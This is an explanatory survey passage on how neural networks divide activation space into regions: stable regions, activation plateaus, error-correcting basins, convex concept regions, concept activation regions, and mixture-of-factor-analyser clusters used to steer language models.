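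A straight line can be a sign of stability because, if the output changes slowly and evenly from A to B, dividing by the small total change produces a straight line from 0 to 1. The division also removes the size of the total change, so the shape of a curve alone is only indirect evidence that two activations share a region.

The researchers tested whether the pattern was general on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. They used three Qwen2 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 and 7 billion. The median curve again went from flat to steep to flat, and the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. OLMo models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. During training, the jump stopped sharpening earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one.

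The median curve could have sharpened because more regions appeared or because the existing borders narrowed. To find out which, Janiak and colleagues coloured flat slices of activation space by how closely the model's output at each point matched its outputs for three real activations. Early in training, the colours blended smoothly. Later, they formed solid patches with narrow borders, and in some slices a patch seemed to split in two.

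### Many linear regions in one stable region

The researchers then compared stable regions with linear regions in the smallest Qwen2 model. Its feed-forward blocks contain gates, units that let a signal through or hold it back, and a gate changing sign is roughly like a ReLU neuron switching on or off. In the last layer alone, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates had different signs at the two ends of a path, yet the output usually jumped only once along the way. The gate count underestimates the number of linear-region boundaries crossed, because it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that switched and then switched back.

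A small invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the output along the path is

10·ReLU(α − 0.45) − 10·ReLU(α − 0.55)

The output is 0 until α = 0.45, climbs to 1 by α = 0.55, and stays there because the two neurons' slopes cancel. These two neurons produce the whole jump. Adding a thousand neurons with tiny outgoing weights that switch at other points would barely change the curve, but the path would then pass through about a thousand linear regions.

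A region-based feature could therefore be a stable region, which depends on what the model does, rather than a linear region, which depends on the state of every neuron. If meaning depends on the model's behaviour, most boundaries between linear regions don't affect it, which may be why boundary density differed so little between classes in InceptionV1. Counting switches gives the two neurons that cause the jump the same weight as the thousand that have no effect.

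Black and colleagues define a feature as nearby regions with similar local maps, which only partly fits this picture. The linear regions inside a plateau do have similar local maps, because the output hardly changes there and all the slopes are close to zero. But the slopes are also close to zero on the next plateau, so telling the two apart requires the output itself.

It is less clear that stable regions correspond to meanings. Janiak and colleagues found that the pairs of prompts with the gentlest curves, whose steepest slope was below 1.2, always ended in the same token. Many of these pairs had little else in common, such as two passages from different books that both stopped at "the". Pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different tokens. After only one layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly the token at its own position, so these regions may separate tokens more than meanings.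 When they mixed activations after the seventh layer of a Qwen2 model instead, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts also differed less in shape. The researchers suggest that more capable models distinguish more finely between prompts, so that even similar prompts can fall in different regions. They describe their evidence about the size of stable regions as indirect, because they did not measure the regions' volume or count them. They had seen similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

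### Plateaus and candidate features

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, later linked the plateaus mainly to the feed-forward layers, the layers whose neurons create region boundaries. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement, which suggests that each layer removes part of the disturbance.

Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that plateaus arise because the model corrects errors. A network that computes with features in superposition has to remove the interference without removing the features. But any model that is usually right would have plateaus, because many slightly different inputs call for the same answer, and a model that reacted strongly to every small difference would often be wrong. To tell these explanations apart, we need to test whether the model resists some changes more than others.

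In an early experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 seemed to react more when they pushed an activation towards another real activation than in a random direction. They later added a note that they were less confident in this, because the choice of comparison might explain much of the difference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They obtained candidate feature directions by averaging the activation differences between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an activation towards one of these directions, keeping its length the same, and recorded the angle at which later activations had changed by more than a set amount. This angle marks the end of the plateau in that direction. They repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions and summarised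 the results with an exponent, p.

If p is 2, then after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, an equal mixture reaches the edge of the plateau as soon as either direction does alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to be pushed further. The fitted equation implies that the sine of the angle has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

| Directions | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
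|---|---|---|
| Matched sentences | 2.30 | about 5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | about 3% |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.02 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.02 | under 1% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-9B, and the result for matched sentences also held in five other models. The edge of a plateau is therefore slightly closer along directions that seem to carry meaning than along mixtures of them, as error correction predicts. The effect is small, but the directions are only approximate. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions tilted moderately away from them.

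The work also shows that at least one Gemma model does have plateaus, although it measured them differently from Janiak and colleagues. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not treat a high exponent as proof of a feature. When they searched for directions that maximise the exponent, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also accept that plateaus might reflect a model's general robustness, or a tendency to push unusual activations back towards typical ones.

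### Basins around natural activations

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, made artificial activations by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder. Some of these resembled real activations in other tests, but they did not have plateaus around them like those around real ones. So a sum of plausible directions can leave out something the model depends on.

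Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a related difference between natural and artificial activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation through a full circle and measured how fast the output of a group of layers changed. The layers bring nearby activations closer together where the output changes slowly, in areas the researchers call *basins*, and push them apart where it changes fast. They usually found a fast stretch, or barrier, between two natural activations, whereas artificial activations with similar overall statistics usually shared a single basin.

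Some of the basins had a recognisable meaning. When the researchers varied Llama activations along directions between languages, they found one basin each for English, Chinese and Greek, with the English basin by far the largest. As they moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the model's next token changed from English to Chinese.

Finlayson and colleagues used this to improve steering, which adds a direction to an activation to change what a model writes. The usual method adds the same amount every time. They instead chose the amount for each activation so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. They tested both methods on 10,000 tokens of English web text from a different source than the text used to tune the fixed amount.

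| How much of the direction to add | Next token is Chinese | Next token is in another script |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed amount | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Enough to reach the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best amount for each token, found by trial | 82.4% | 3.9% |

(The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, do not belong to a particular language.) This is stronger evidence than a count of boundaries, because using the shape of the basins to predict how far to push improved the result. The gain over a well-chosen fixed amount is modest, however, and the method still needs a direction to specify the change in meaning, since the basin shows only how much of that change to add. This is close to what Black and colleagues had hoped region boundaries would do for directions, but these boundaries are drawn from the model's behaviour instead of from individual neurons.

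The same approach worked for refusal, though only in a few examples. When the researchers moved the first token of Llama's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusing, the model refused to answer, and its later tokens fell in that basin too. They expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts. Those cases would show whether the basins correspond to meaning or only to the identity of the token.

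## Human concepts as regions of activation space

Linear regions, plateaus and basins all come from the network, and a person has to work out afterwards what they mean. A researcher can instead start with a human concept, collect examples of it, such as photographs that contain stripes, and look for the region of activation space that the network maps them to. The border of such a region need not follow the borders between linear regions.

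### Conceptual spaces

The idea that a concept is a region comes from the study of the human mind. Gärdenfors argues in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* that people sort information into domains such as colour, shape and force, each with a geometric structure. He proposes that natural concepts are convex regions of these domains. Natural concepts are roughly those that many languages have a word for and that people learn without much instruction.

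A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, which should help people generalise from a few examples. Someone who knows that two shades are both called "red" can infer that the shades between them are red too.

Convexity also follows from a simple theory in which people compare each new thing with a typical example of every category and choose the category whose example is nearest. The points nearer to one typical example than to another lie on one side of a hyperplane, so each category is convex for the same reason that a linear region is. *Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) reports that categories of colour, taste and vowel sounds regularly turn out to be convex.

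*From Actions to Effects* (Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien, 2018) applies the idea to the sentence "Victoria hit Oscar". Without more context, a listener imagines a typical hit, near the centre of the region for hitting. The listener knows that such a hit causes typical pain, which lies well inside the region for pain. If pain depends continuously on force, a slightly harder or softer hit will still hurt.

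Combining two convex concepts with "and" gives another convex concept. If two points are both red and round, every point between them is also red and round, because "red" and "round" are each convex. Combining two convex concepts with "or" may not give a convex concept. For example, the temperatures "below 0 or above 100 degrees" include −10 and 110, but not 50, which is halfway between them.

One can build a network that stores concepts in this way. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) trained one on simple images of coloured shapes, with separate coordinates for colour, size, shape and position. It represents "red" as a bell curve along the colour coordinate, so a shade can be more or less red. However, training had to include each concept's name and domain. Most networks are trained without this information, so one has to measure whether their concepts are convex.

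### One concept in two layers

The answer can change from one layer to the next. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

At most one of the neurons is on at a time, so h1 + h2 equals the size of the difference between the inputs. The concept "h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5" therefore applies when either x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5 or x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.5. These two cases form separate regions of input space, one on each side of the diagonal. The concept applies to the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not to their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where x1 and x2 are equal.

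In the hidden layer, the same two inputs become the points h = (1, 0) and h = (0, 1). The concept covers everything on one side of the line h1 + h2 = 0.5, so it is convex, and a direction with a threshold describes it completely. The midpoint of the two points is also (0.5, 0.5), but h1 + h2 is now 1, so the midpoint falls inside the concept.

No input produces that midpoint, though, because the two neurons are never on together. All possible activations lie on the two axes, which form an L, and the concept covers the outer part of each arm. The concept is a single convex region if the empty space between the arms counts as part of it, but otherwise it is still in two pieces. The shape of a concept therefore depends on the layer and on whether it includes activations that no input produces.

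It also depends on the network. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, this concept is the same as "exactly one input is on". The XOR network represented that concept as a single band, which did contain the input (0.5, 0.5). Both shapes fit the four labelled examples equally well.

### Measuring convexity in trained networks

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity layer by layer, using two measures that treat the empty space differently.

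The Euclidean measure takes two inputs that the network puts in the same class and finds their activations in the chosen layer. It places ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between these activations and runs the rest of the network from each one. The score is the share of these points that the network puts in the same class as the two inputs, averaged over many pairs. The tests for stable regions mix two activations in a similar way.

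The graph measure uses only activations of real data. It links each data point to its ten nearest neighbours, picks two points in the same class, and finds the shortest path between them along the links. The score is the share of intermediate points on this path that belong to the class. It is 1 if the two points are direct neighbours and 0 if no path joins them.

In the hidden layer of the two-neuron network, the Euclidean score for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, because every mixture has a sum of exactly 1. For the graph score, suppose data points lie every 0.2 along both arms and only points 0.2 apart are linked. The shortest path runs down one arm to the origin and up the other, passing through nine points on the way. Four of these have the concept, so the score is 4/9, or about 0.44. Conversely, a class that forms a curved band can have a high graph score and a low Euclidean one.

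Tětková and colleagues tested five networks that had learned from data without class labels, for example by filling in missing words. They added one linear layer to each and trained only that layer to predict the classes. They then fine-tuned the networks by training the earlier layers on the classes as well. The last column of the table shows the graph score before fine-tuning when they assigned the class labels at random.

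| Data | Classes | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Graph score, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.1% |
| Movements recorded at the wrist | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 25.1% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Images of blood cells | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 12.7% |

With random labels, the score is about one divided by the number of classes, which is the chance that any point on a path has the right label. The real scores were well above this in every network, and fine-tuning generally raised them. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. For wrist movements, the Euclidean score was already about 80% in the first layer measured.

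Some of this convexity is unavoidable. The last layer gives each class a score that is a weighted sum of the activation's values. If "cat" has the highest score at both ends of a line, it has the highest score everywhere between them, so the Euclidean measure always gives 100% there. The graph measure can still give less. Tětková and colleagues suggest that some classes consist of several separate groups, and that the shortest path between two newsgroup posts may run through a closely related topic.

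Random labels are also an easy baseline to beat, because they scatter each class across the whole space. Any class whose members lie close together will score higher, whether or not it is convex. Each region contains everything the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes. Before fine-tuning, the photograph network was wrong more than half the time, so its regions only partly matched the human categories they were named after.

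Tětková and colleagues tested whether convexity helps learning by comparing each class's convexity before fine-tuning with the share of its members that the network recognised afterwards. The correlation was 0.24 for the Euclidean measure and 0.22 for the graph measure. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation between classes, though they call the association strong. Classes that are easy to tell apart from the others might also be both more convex and better recognised, even if convexity has no effect on learning. The comparison also doesn't test learning from a few examples, which Gärdenfors's theory predicts convexity should help. The network for newsgroup posts, for instance, had 10,000 training examples.

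These figures come from the 2023 preprint of work that *Nature Communications* published in 2025. The preprint's correlations support only a weak tendency for models with more convex regions to learn better. Jensen (2025), summarising the work for the researchers' university in *Peeking inside AI brains*, stated the link more strongly: "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn". In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up on image models, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity also correlates with how closely a model agrees with data on human behaviour.

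### From concept directions to concept regions

Most researchers who start from labelled examples of a concept look for a direction in activation space. In the usual method, as *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes it, they train a linear probe to separate the activations of examples with the concept from those of examples without it. The *concept activation vector* is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the side with the concept. The TCAV score relates the concept to one of the network's classes. It is the share of that class's inputs for which shifting the activations slightly along the vector would raise the network's score for the class.

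*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses directions in activation space to look for new concepts in a chess program. It justifies this choice by saying that directions have worked surprisingly well for a wide range of concepts, but accepts that they may miss concepts that have other shapes in activation space.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain how such a concept could arise. Suppose a network classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer can use only flat boundaries, so training has to place the four animals where flat boundaries can separate them. Nothing in training requires a flat boundary between striped and plain animals. For example, the tigers could be at (0, 0), the zebras at (1, 1), the lions at (1, 0) and the cows at (0, 1). A straight line can then separate any one animal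 from the other three, but no straight line can separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows, as with XOR.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore require only that examples with the concept and examples without it form different clusters. To find the region, they measure how close a point h is to each example e with a function called a kernel. They mostly used

κ(h, e) = exp(−γ²·‖h − e‖²)

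which is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how fast it falls. The *concept density* at h is the average of κ over the examples with the concept, minus the average over the examples without it. The simplest concept activation region is the set of points where the density is positive.

In the square, with one example per corner and γ = 1, the average kernel value at the tiger corner is (1 + 0.14)/2 = 0.57 for striped examples and 0.37 for plain ones. The density there is the difference, 0.20, which is positive, so the corner belongs to the region. The density at the lion corner is −0.20. The region consists of two opposite quarters of the plane that meet at the centre of the square. It is not convex, because lines from tigers to zebras that run just above or below the diagonal leave the region near the centre.

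For larger sets of examples, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the density with a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but needs only some of the examples to set the region's border. They also replaced the TCAV score with the TCAR score, which is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall in the region. Rotating the whole activation space changes neither the region nor the score, because the kernel depends only on distances, but it can change activation patterns, which depend on the neurons' axes.

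### How well concept regions work

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. They found each region using 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested the region on 100 new examples. Regions were substantially more accurate than directions, especially in later layers. For 112 bird concepts, such as wing colour, regions were about 93% accurate in the layer before the output. In some earlier layers of the bird network, several of the classifiers did no better than chance.

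They attribute the widening gap to the number of dimensions. Early layers have more neurons, and with enough dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any two sets of examples. Later layers have fewer neurons, so the shape of the border matters more.

They then compared the TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of examples in each class that have the concept, according to human labels. The table shows the correlations.

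| Data | TCAR (regions) | TCAV (directions) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV scores wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings, for example, and failed to link the digit 2 with curves. But comparing the scores with the true share of class members that have a concept favours regions. A TCAR score is the proportion of a class's members whose activations fall in the concept's region, so it has to match the true share if the region is accurate. A TCAV score estimates whether more of the concept would raise the network's score for the class, and there is no reason why that should equal the share.

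A region in several pieces can also be accurate without capturing what its pieces have in common. The region for "stripes" in the square also fits "tiger or zebra". To tell the two apart, one would need to test whether another kind of striped animal falls inside. Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts that go with particular classes, so their region for "loop" might just collect the digits that have loops. A convex region would at least imply that the points between its examples also belong to the concept.

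Their medical example has a similar problem. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict which of them died of it. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5. The grade was not among the inputs, but the two scores doctors calculate it from were. Classifiers trained on the network's activations recognised each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy, and Crabbé and van der Schaar concluded that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But any layer that preserves the two scores also preserves the grade. The classifiers also used a linear kernel, which gives a flat border, so a direction would have been enough to represent each grade.

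The result can also change with the choice of examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that accuracy on handwritten digits stopped improving beyond about 200 examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) repeated the method with different samples on BERT, an older language model, using film reviews and concepts such as "positive adjective". The variance of the TCAR score followed a curve of the form a/N + b, where N is the number of examples, which approaches b as N grows. The value of b was 0.004 in one layer and 0.037 in a slightly later one. If the curve holds for large samples, the TCAR score in the later layer would keep a standard deviation of about 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, however many examples one collected.

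### Whether the network uses the concept

The main objection to labelled regions is that they show where examples lie, but not whether the network uses the concept. Suppose the two-neuron network had a third input, x3, and a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x3), with no outgoing connections. A classifier could find a perfect region for "x3 exceeds 0.5", and the TCAR scores would match the true shares exactly, even though the network's output would not depend on x3.

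The TCAV score partly avoids this problem because it depends on how the output responds. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) takes a positive response to mean that the concept contributes to the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar extend this test to regions. They calculate the direction in which the concept density rises fastest at a given activation, which may differ between activations, and check whether a small push in that direction raises the class score. In the example, the push would be along h3, the output would not change, and the test would correctly give zero.

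This reply has two limits. With the kernel above, the density is almost flat far from all the examples, so the result there is close to zero even if the network uses the concept. *Explaining Explainability* also found that concept directions can be entangled, so a push towards one concept may also be a push towards another. For example, if most photographs of cows also show grass, a push towards "grass" may raise the score for "cow" only because it makes the activation more like that of a cow.

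The Euclidean measure of Tětková and colleagues tests more than a small change in activation, because it runs the rest of the network on points along the whole line between two examples' activations. But it applies only to classes that the network, or a layer added to it, already predicts. It may also test activations that no input produces, such as (0.5, 0.5) in the two-neuron network. To show that a network uses "stripes" to recognise zebras, a researcher would have to change whether the activation lies in the region for stripes, keep everything else about the animal the same, and see whether the network's answer changes.

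## Regions learned from the activations of language models

Finding a concept region requires labelled examples. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to find regions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and looked for their meanings afterwards. Black and colleagues had clustered the activations of GPT-2 small in 2022, but Shafran and colleagues also modelled how activations vary within each cluster. They then tested whether moving an activation towards a cluster changes the model's output.

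### A mixture of factor analysers

The method is a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It treats each activation as a member of one of K clusters. A cluster has a mean, which fixes its position in activation space, and a few directions along which its members mostly differ from one another. For an activation x in cluster k, the model is

x = μ_k + W_k·z + ε

Here μ_k is the cluster mean. (Shafran and colleagues call it a centroid, but it is not a Jacobian centroid, which summarises a region's local map.) The columns of W_k are the cluster's directions, and z lists how far x lies along each of them. The last term, ε, is noise that affects each coordinate separately. The model assumes that z and ε follow bell curves, so each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud with the covariance matrix

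C_k = W_k·W_kᵀ + Ψ

This matrix describes how much the members vary along each coordinate and how pairs of coordinates vary together. Ψ contains the variance of the noise and is the same for every cluster.

Using only a few directions per cluster keeps the model small. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a full covariance matrix would take about 8.4 million numbers per cluster, while ten directions take about 41,000. Using many clusters helps with curved data. *VB Mixtures of Factor Analysers* explains that data with many coordinates often lie close to a surface with few dimensions, but if the surface curves, a flat piece fits it only locally.

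Training adjusts the clusters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The trained model then gives the probability that an activation belongs to cluster k, which is the cluster's *responsibility* for it:

R_k(x) = π_k·N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j·N(x; μ_j, C_j)

The weight π_k is the share of all activations that belong to cluster k, and N is that cluster's probability density at x.

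As an invented example, take activations with two numbers and two equally common clusters. Cluster A has its mean at (0, 0) and the direction (2, 0). Cluster B has its mean at (4, 0) and the direction (0, 2). The noise has a variance of 1 in each coordinate, so A has a variance of 2² + 1 = 5 horizontally and 1 vertically, and B has the reverse. The responsibilities depend on the squared distances from the two means, after dividing each coordinate's part by its variance:

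d_A² = x1²/5 + x2²
d_B² = (x1 − 4)² + x2²/5
R_A = 1 / (1 + exp((d_A² − d_B²)/2))

| Point | Distance from A's mean | Distance from B's mean | R_A | R_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| (8, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The point (2, 1) is equally far from both means, but it more probably belongs to A because A's cloud stretches horizontally. The model also estimates where the point lies within A, using

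ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹·WᵀΨ⁻¹·(x − μ)

For A this is 2·x1/(1 + 4), or 0.8. Multiplying this value by A's direction gives an offset of (1.6, 0) from the mean, and the model treats the rest of the activation as noise.

The two clusters are equally probable on the hyperbola (x1 − 5)² − x2² = 5. A is more probable in two separate areas, one on each side of B, and (8, 0) lies in the far one. If both clusters had the same shape, the boundary would be a straight line. The regions of a ReLU network, by contrast, are always convex, with flat sides and no degrees of membership.

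A ReLU boundary is where a neuron switches on or off, while an MFA boundary is where one group of activations becomes more probable than another. The later layers may apply many different local maps inside one MFA region, and the method does not check whether they do.

### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on activations from layers about a third and two-thirds of the way through each model. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters, with ten directions per cluster. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations.

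Some regions cover a whole theme, such as film genres, while others contain a single word, such as "National", in different contexts. In these two examples, the cluster mean gives the topic and the cluster's directions narrow it down. In the genre region, moving an activation towards the mean made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and adding one of the directions favoured "detective" and "espionage". In the "National" region, moving towards the mean favoured "Association" and "Museum", adding one direction favoured "League" and "Hockey", and adding another favoured "Commission" and "Congress".

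Mixtures with more clusters had a larger share of narrow regions. In Gemma, large mixtures shifted towards narrow regions, while in Llama most regions stayed broad even with 32,000 clusters. A language model did the labelling, and the researchers checked its labels against people's. Three people agreed perfectly on whether each of 29 regions was broad or narrow. Their average agreement on whether the directions captured differences in meaning or in grammar and form was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

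Some concepts extend over several regions. One group of neighbouring regions in the study covers emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. To see how common this is, Shafran and colleagues found the three nearest cluster means to each of 670 clusters from the mixtures with 8,000 clusters. They used a language model to judge whether these neighbours were on the same theme as the original cluster. By this measure, 61% of the clusters had at least one neighbour on the same theme, 36% had at least two, and 20% had all three. They give no figure for randomly chosen clusters, so it is hard to say how much of the similarity in theme is due to nearness. The result also brings back the problem of which neighbouring regions to group together.

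### Were the regions easier to interpret?

An MFA describes an activation with two parts, a cluster mean and an offset from it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds up many directions. The researchers split 50 activations into parts with each method, decided which parts were interpretable, and calculated

interpretable share = total length of the interpretable parts / total length of all parts

The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs, but the tests for the two methods were different. An SAE feature passed if a language model classified its published description as related to the text around the token. These descriptions were generated automatically, so a feature could fail because its description was poor.

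The MFA offset needed no description. Graduate students compared the ten activations closest to it within the cluster with the ten furthest away. The offset passed if the activation shared a clear concept with the closest ten and that concept was absent or much weaker in the furthest ten. SAE features might also have done better if people had judged them by comparing examples.

A high score is also easier to reach with only two parts. If a cluster mean has length 10 and the offset has length 4, the share is 0.71 even if only the mean passes. The score also ignores whatever the parts fail to reconstruct. With 32,000 clusters, MFA reconstructed activations more accurately than the SAEs in two of the four layers and less accurately in the other two, although Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs did better in every setting. The gap between 0.96 and 0.29 therefore shows that MFA gives shorter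 descriptions that people can usually understand, but not that its parts are three times as interpretable.

### Finding where a model stores a fact

The researchers also tested whether the models use these parts. In the localisation tests, they ran a model on two prompts, copied part of an activation from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. The goal in the RAVEL test is to find the part that holds a city's continent, language or country. In the MCQA test, which uses multiple-choice questions, the goal is to find the part that holds the position of the right answer.

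The table shows the scores in per cent. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. For PCA, SAEs and MFA, a supervised step called DBM then selects the relevant parts. The DBM column shows the scores when this step is applied to the activation's original coordinates. DAS learns suitable directions from labelled examples.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
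| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

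MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, but it had the advantage that the researchers trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the SAEs had learned from general text. These mixtures had only 25 to 250 clusters, so the scores are weak evidence about the large mixtures with the film and emotion regions.

To help show what the regions contributed, the researchers also let the selection step use only Gemma's cluster means. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but the MCQA score fell from 80 to 39. A city's continent therefore seems to affect which cluster an activation falls in, while the position of the right answer mostly varies within clusters.

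In the second experiment, Shafran and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser, in effect one cluster covering the whole space. It matched the full mixture on RAVEL, so dividing the space into regions brought no measurable benefit there. On MCQA it scored only about 35 for both models, and the researchers conclude that harder tasks need local regions. But the single analyser had only as many directions as one cluster, far fewer than the mixture had in total. PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and on MCQA it came within three points of the mixture for Gemma and beat it for Llama.

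### Steering towards a region

To steer a model with MFA, the researchers moved an activation part of the way to a cluster mean:

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·μ_k

For SAEs, they added a multiple of a feature's direction. They had the model continue the words "I think that", tried 15 strengths and kept the best. Another language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and they combined the two ratings. On Gemma, the median score was about twice as high for cluster means as for SAE features. On Llama it was about a third higher, though the result was weaker in one of the two layers. Using more clusters did not consistently improve the scores.

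The comparison used the intervention that worked better for each method. In a smaller test on one Gemma layer, the average score for MFA fell from 0.24 to 0.12 when the researchers added cluster means to the activation, and the score for SAEs fell from 0.195 to 0.177 when they moved activations towards a feature's direction. Using the better intervention for each method makes the comparison a fairer test of practical tools, but not a fairer test of regions against directions. Moving halfway to a cluster mean removes half of the original activation, including some of the information about the preceding text. That may be why MFA's output was usually less fluent. In the later Gemma layer, its fluency was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 1.00 for SAEs.

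The target concepts also differed between methods, because the researchers scored each cluster or feature against its own description. A broad theme such as films may be easier to express in a short continuation than a narrow one.

Telling the model what to discuss steered it better than MFA did, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. Directions can therefore steer these models better than MFA's regions did, if researchers have such examples to learn them from.

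Later work by a different group partly supports the steering result, though it used new models and did not repeat the original experiments. *Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) applied MFA to two models that process both images and text, using 8,192 clusters with ten directions each. Some regions contained both image patches and words on one subject, such as polar bears. In most of the conditions tested, moving activations towards cluster means steered the models better than using an SAE or adding the difference between two average activations. Human judges also rated it well above both methods, and about as highly as prompting.

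Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compared ten methods, including MFA and SAEs, on six concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and years. They drew sample points from each method's representation of a concept, moved activations towards them, and checked whether the output stayed on the concept and covered the variety of its members. Flat subspaces offset from the origin worked better than single directions or subspaces through the origin, mostly because of the offset rather than the choice of directions. No method consistently beat prompting.

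This agrees with the finding that cluster means are useful targets for steering. However, the test uses the same intervention for every method, one that suits methods that specify a position. A direction has no position, so its sample points scatter around the origin, and moving an activation towards them mostly shrinks the activation.

### Why curved concepts are hard for directions

The case for regions also rests on the shapes of concepts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents concepts whose values vary smoothly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* The days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually. So the model appears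 to use these shapes, called *manifolds*.

Suppose a concept forms a circle of radius 1, so that two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. If an SAE has eight evenly spaced directions and can use only one at a time, a point halfway between two neighbouring directions is sin 22.5°, or 0.38, away from its best reconstruction. With 16 directions, the largest error is still 0.20. If the SAE can use two neighbouring directions together, it can reconstruct every point exactly, but it uses a different pair on each part of the circle, so no single feature represents the whole concept.

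The interpretability company Goodfire gives two examples from real SAEs. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one feature responds to cold weather at one end of a temperature curve and another responds to extreme heat at the other end. Each label is accurate, but neither describes temperature as a whole. *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore". It lists 23 SAE features that together reconstruct the curve, but none of their labels, which include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Legal opinion party labels", mentions rhyme.

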